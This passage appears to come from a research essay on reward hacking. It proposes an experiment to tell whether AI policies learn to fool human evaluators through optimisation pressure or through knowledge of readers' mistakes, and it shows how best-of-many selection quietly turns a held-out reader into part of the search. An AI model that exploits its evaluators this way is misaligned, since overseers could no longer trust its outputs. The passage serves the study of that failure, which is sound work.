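A direct test of the four cases would need two copies of one policy, one of them trained on accurate material about the mistakes readers make. The experimenter would optimise one version of each copy against a model of one group of readers, and train another version without any reader's scores. A second group of readers would then judge all four versions on questions with known answers. If queries matter most, the two optimised versions should fool these readers more often than the other two. If knowledge matters most, the two versions trained on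 the material about readers should fool them more often, with or without optimisation.

A held-out reader can also stop being held out by accident. If a developer trains 20 versions of the ignorant agent, shows one essay from each to the same reader and releases the version that the reader likes best, the reader's verdicts have become part of a search. If each essay has a 1% chance of containing an exploit that fools the reader, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 18%. Retraining the evaluator on new human judgements involves the same trade-off on a larger scale, because every judgement that corrects the evaluator also gives the optimiser information about what people will accept.
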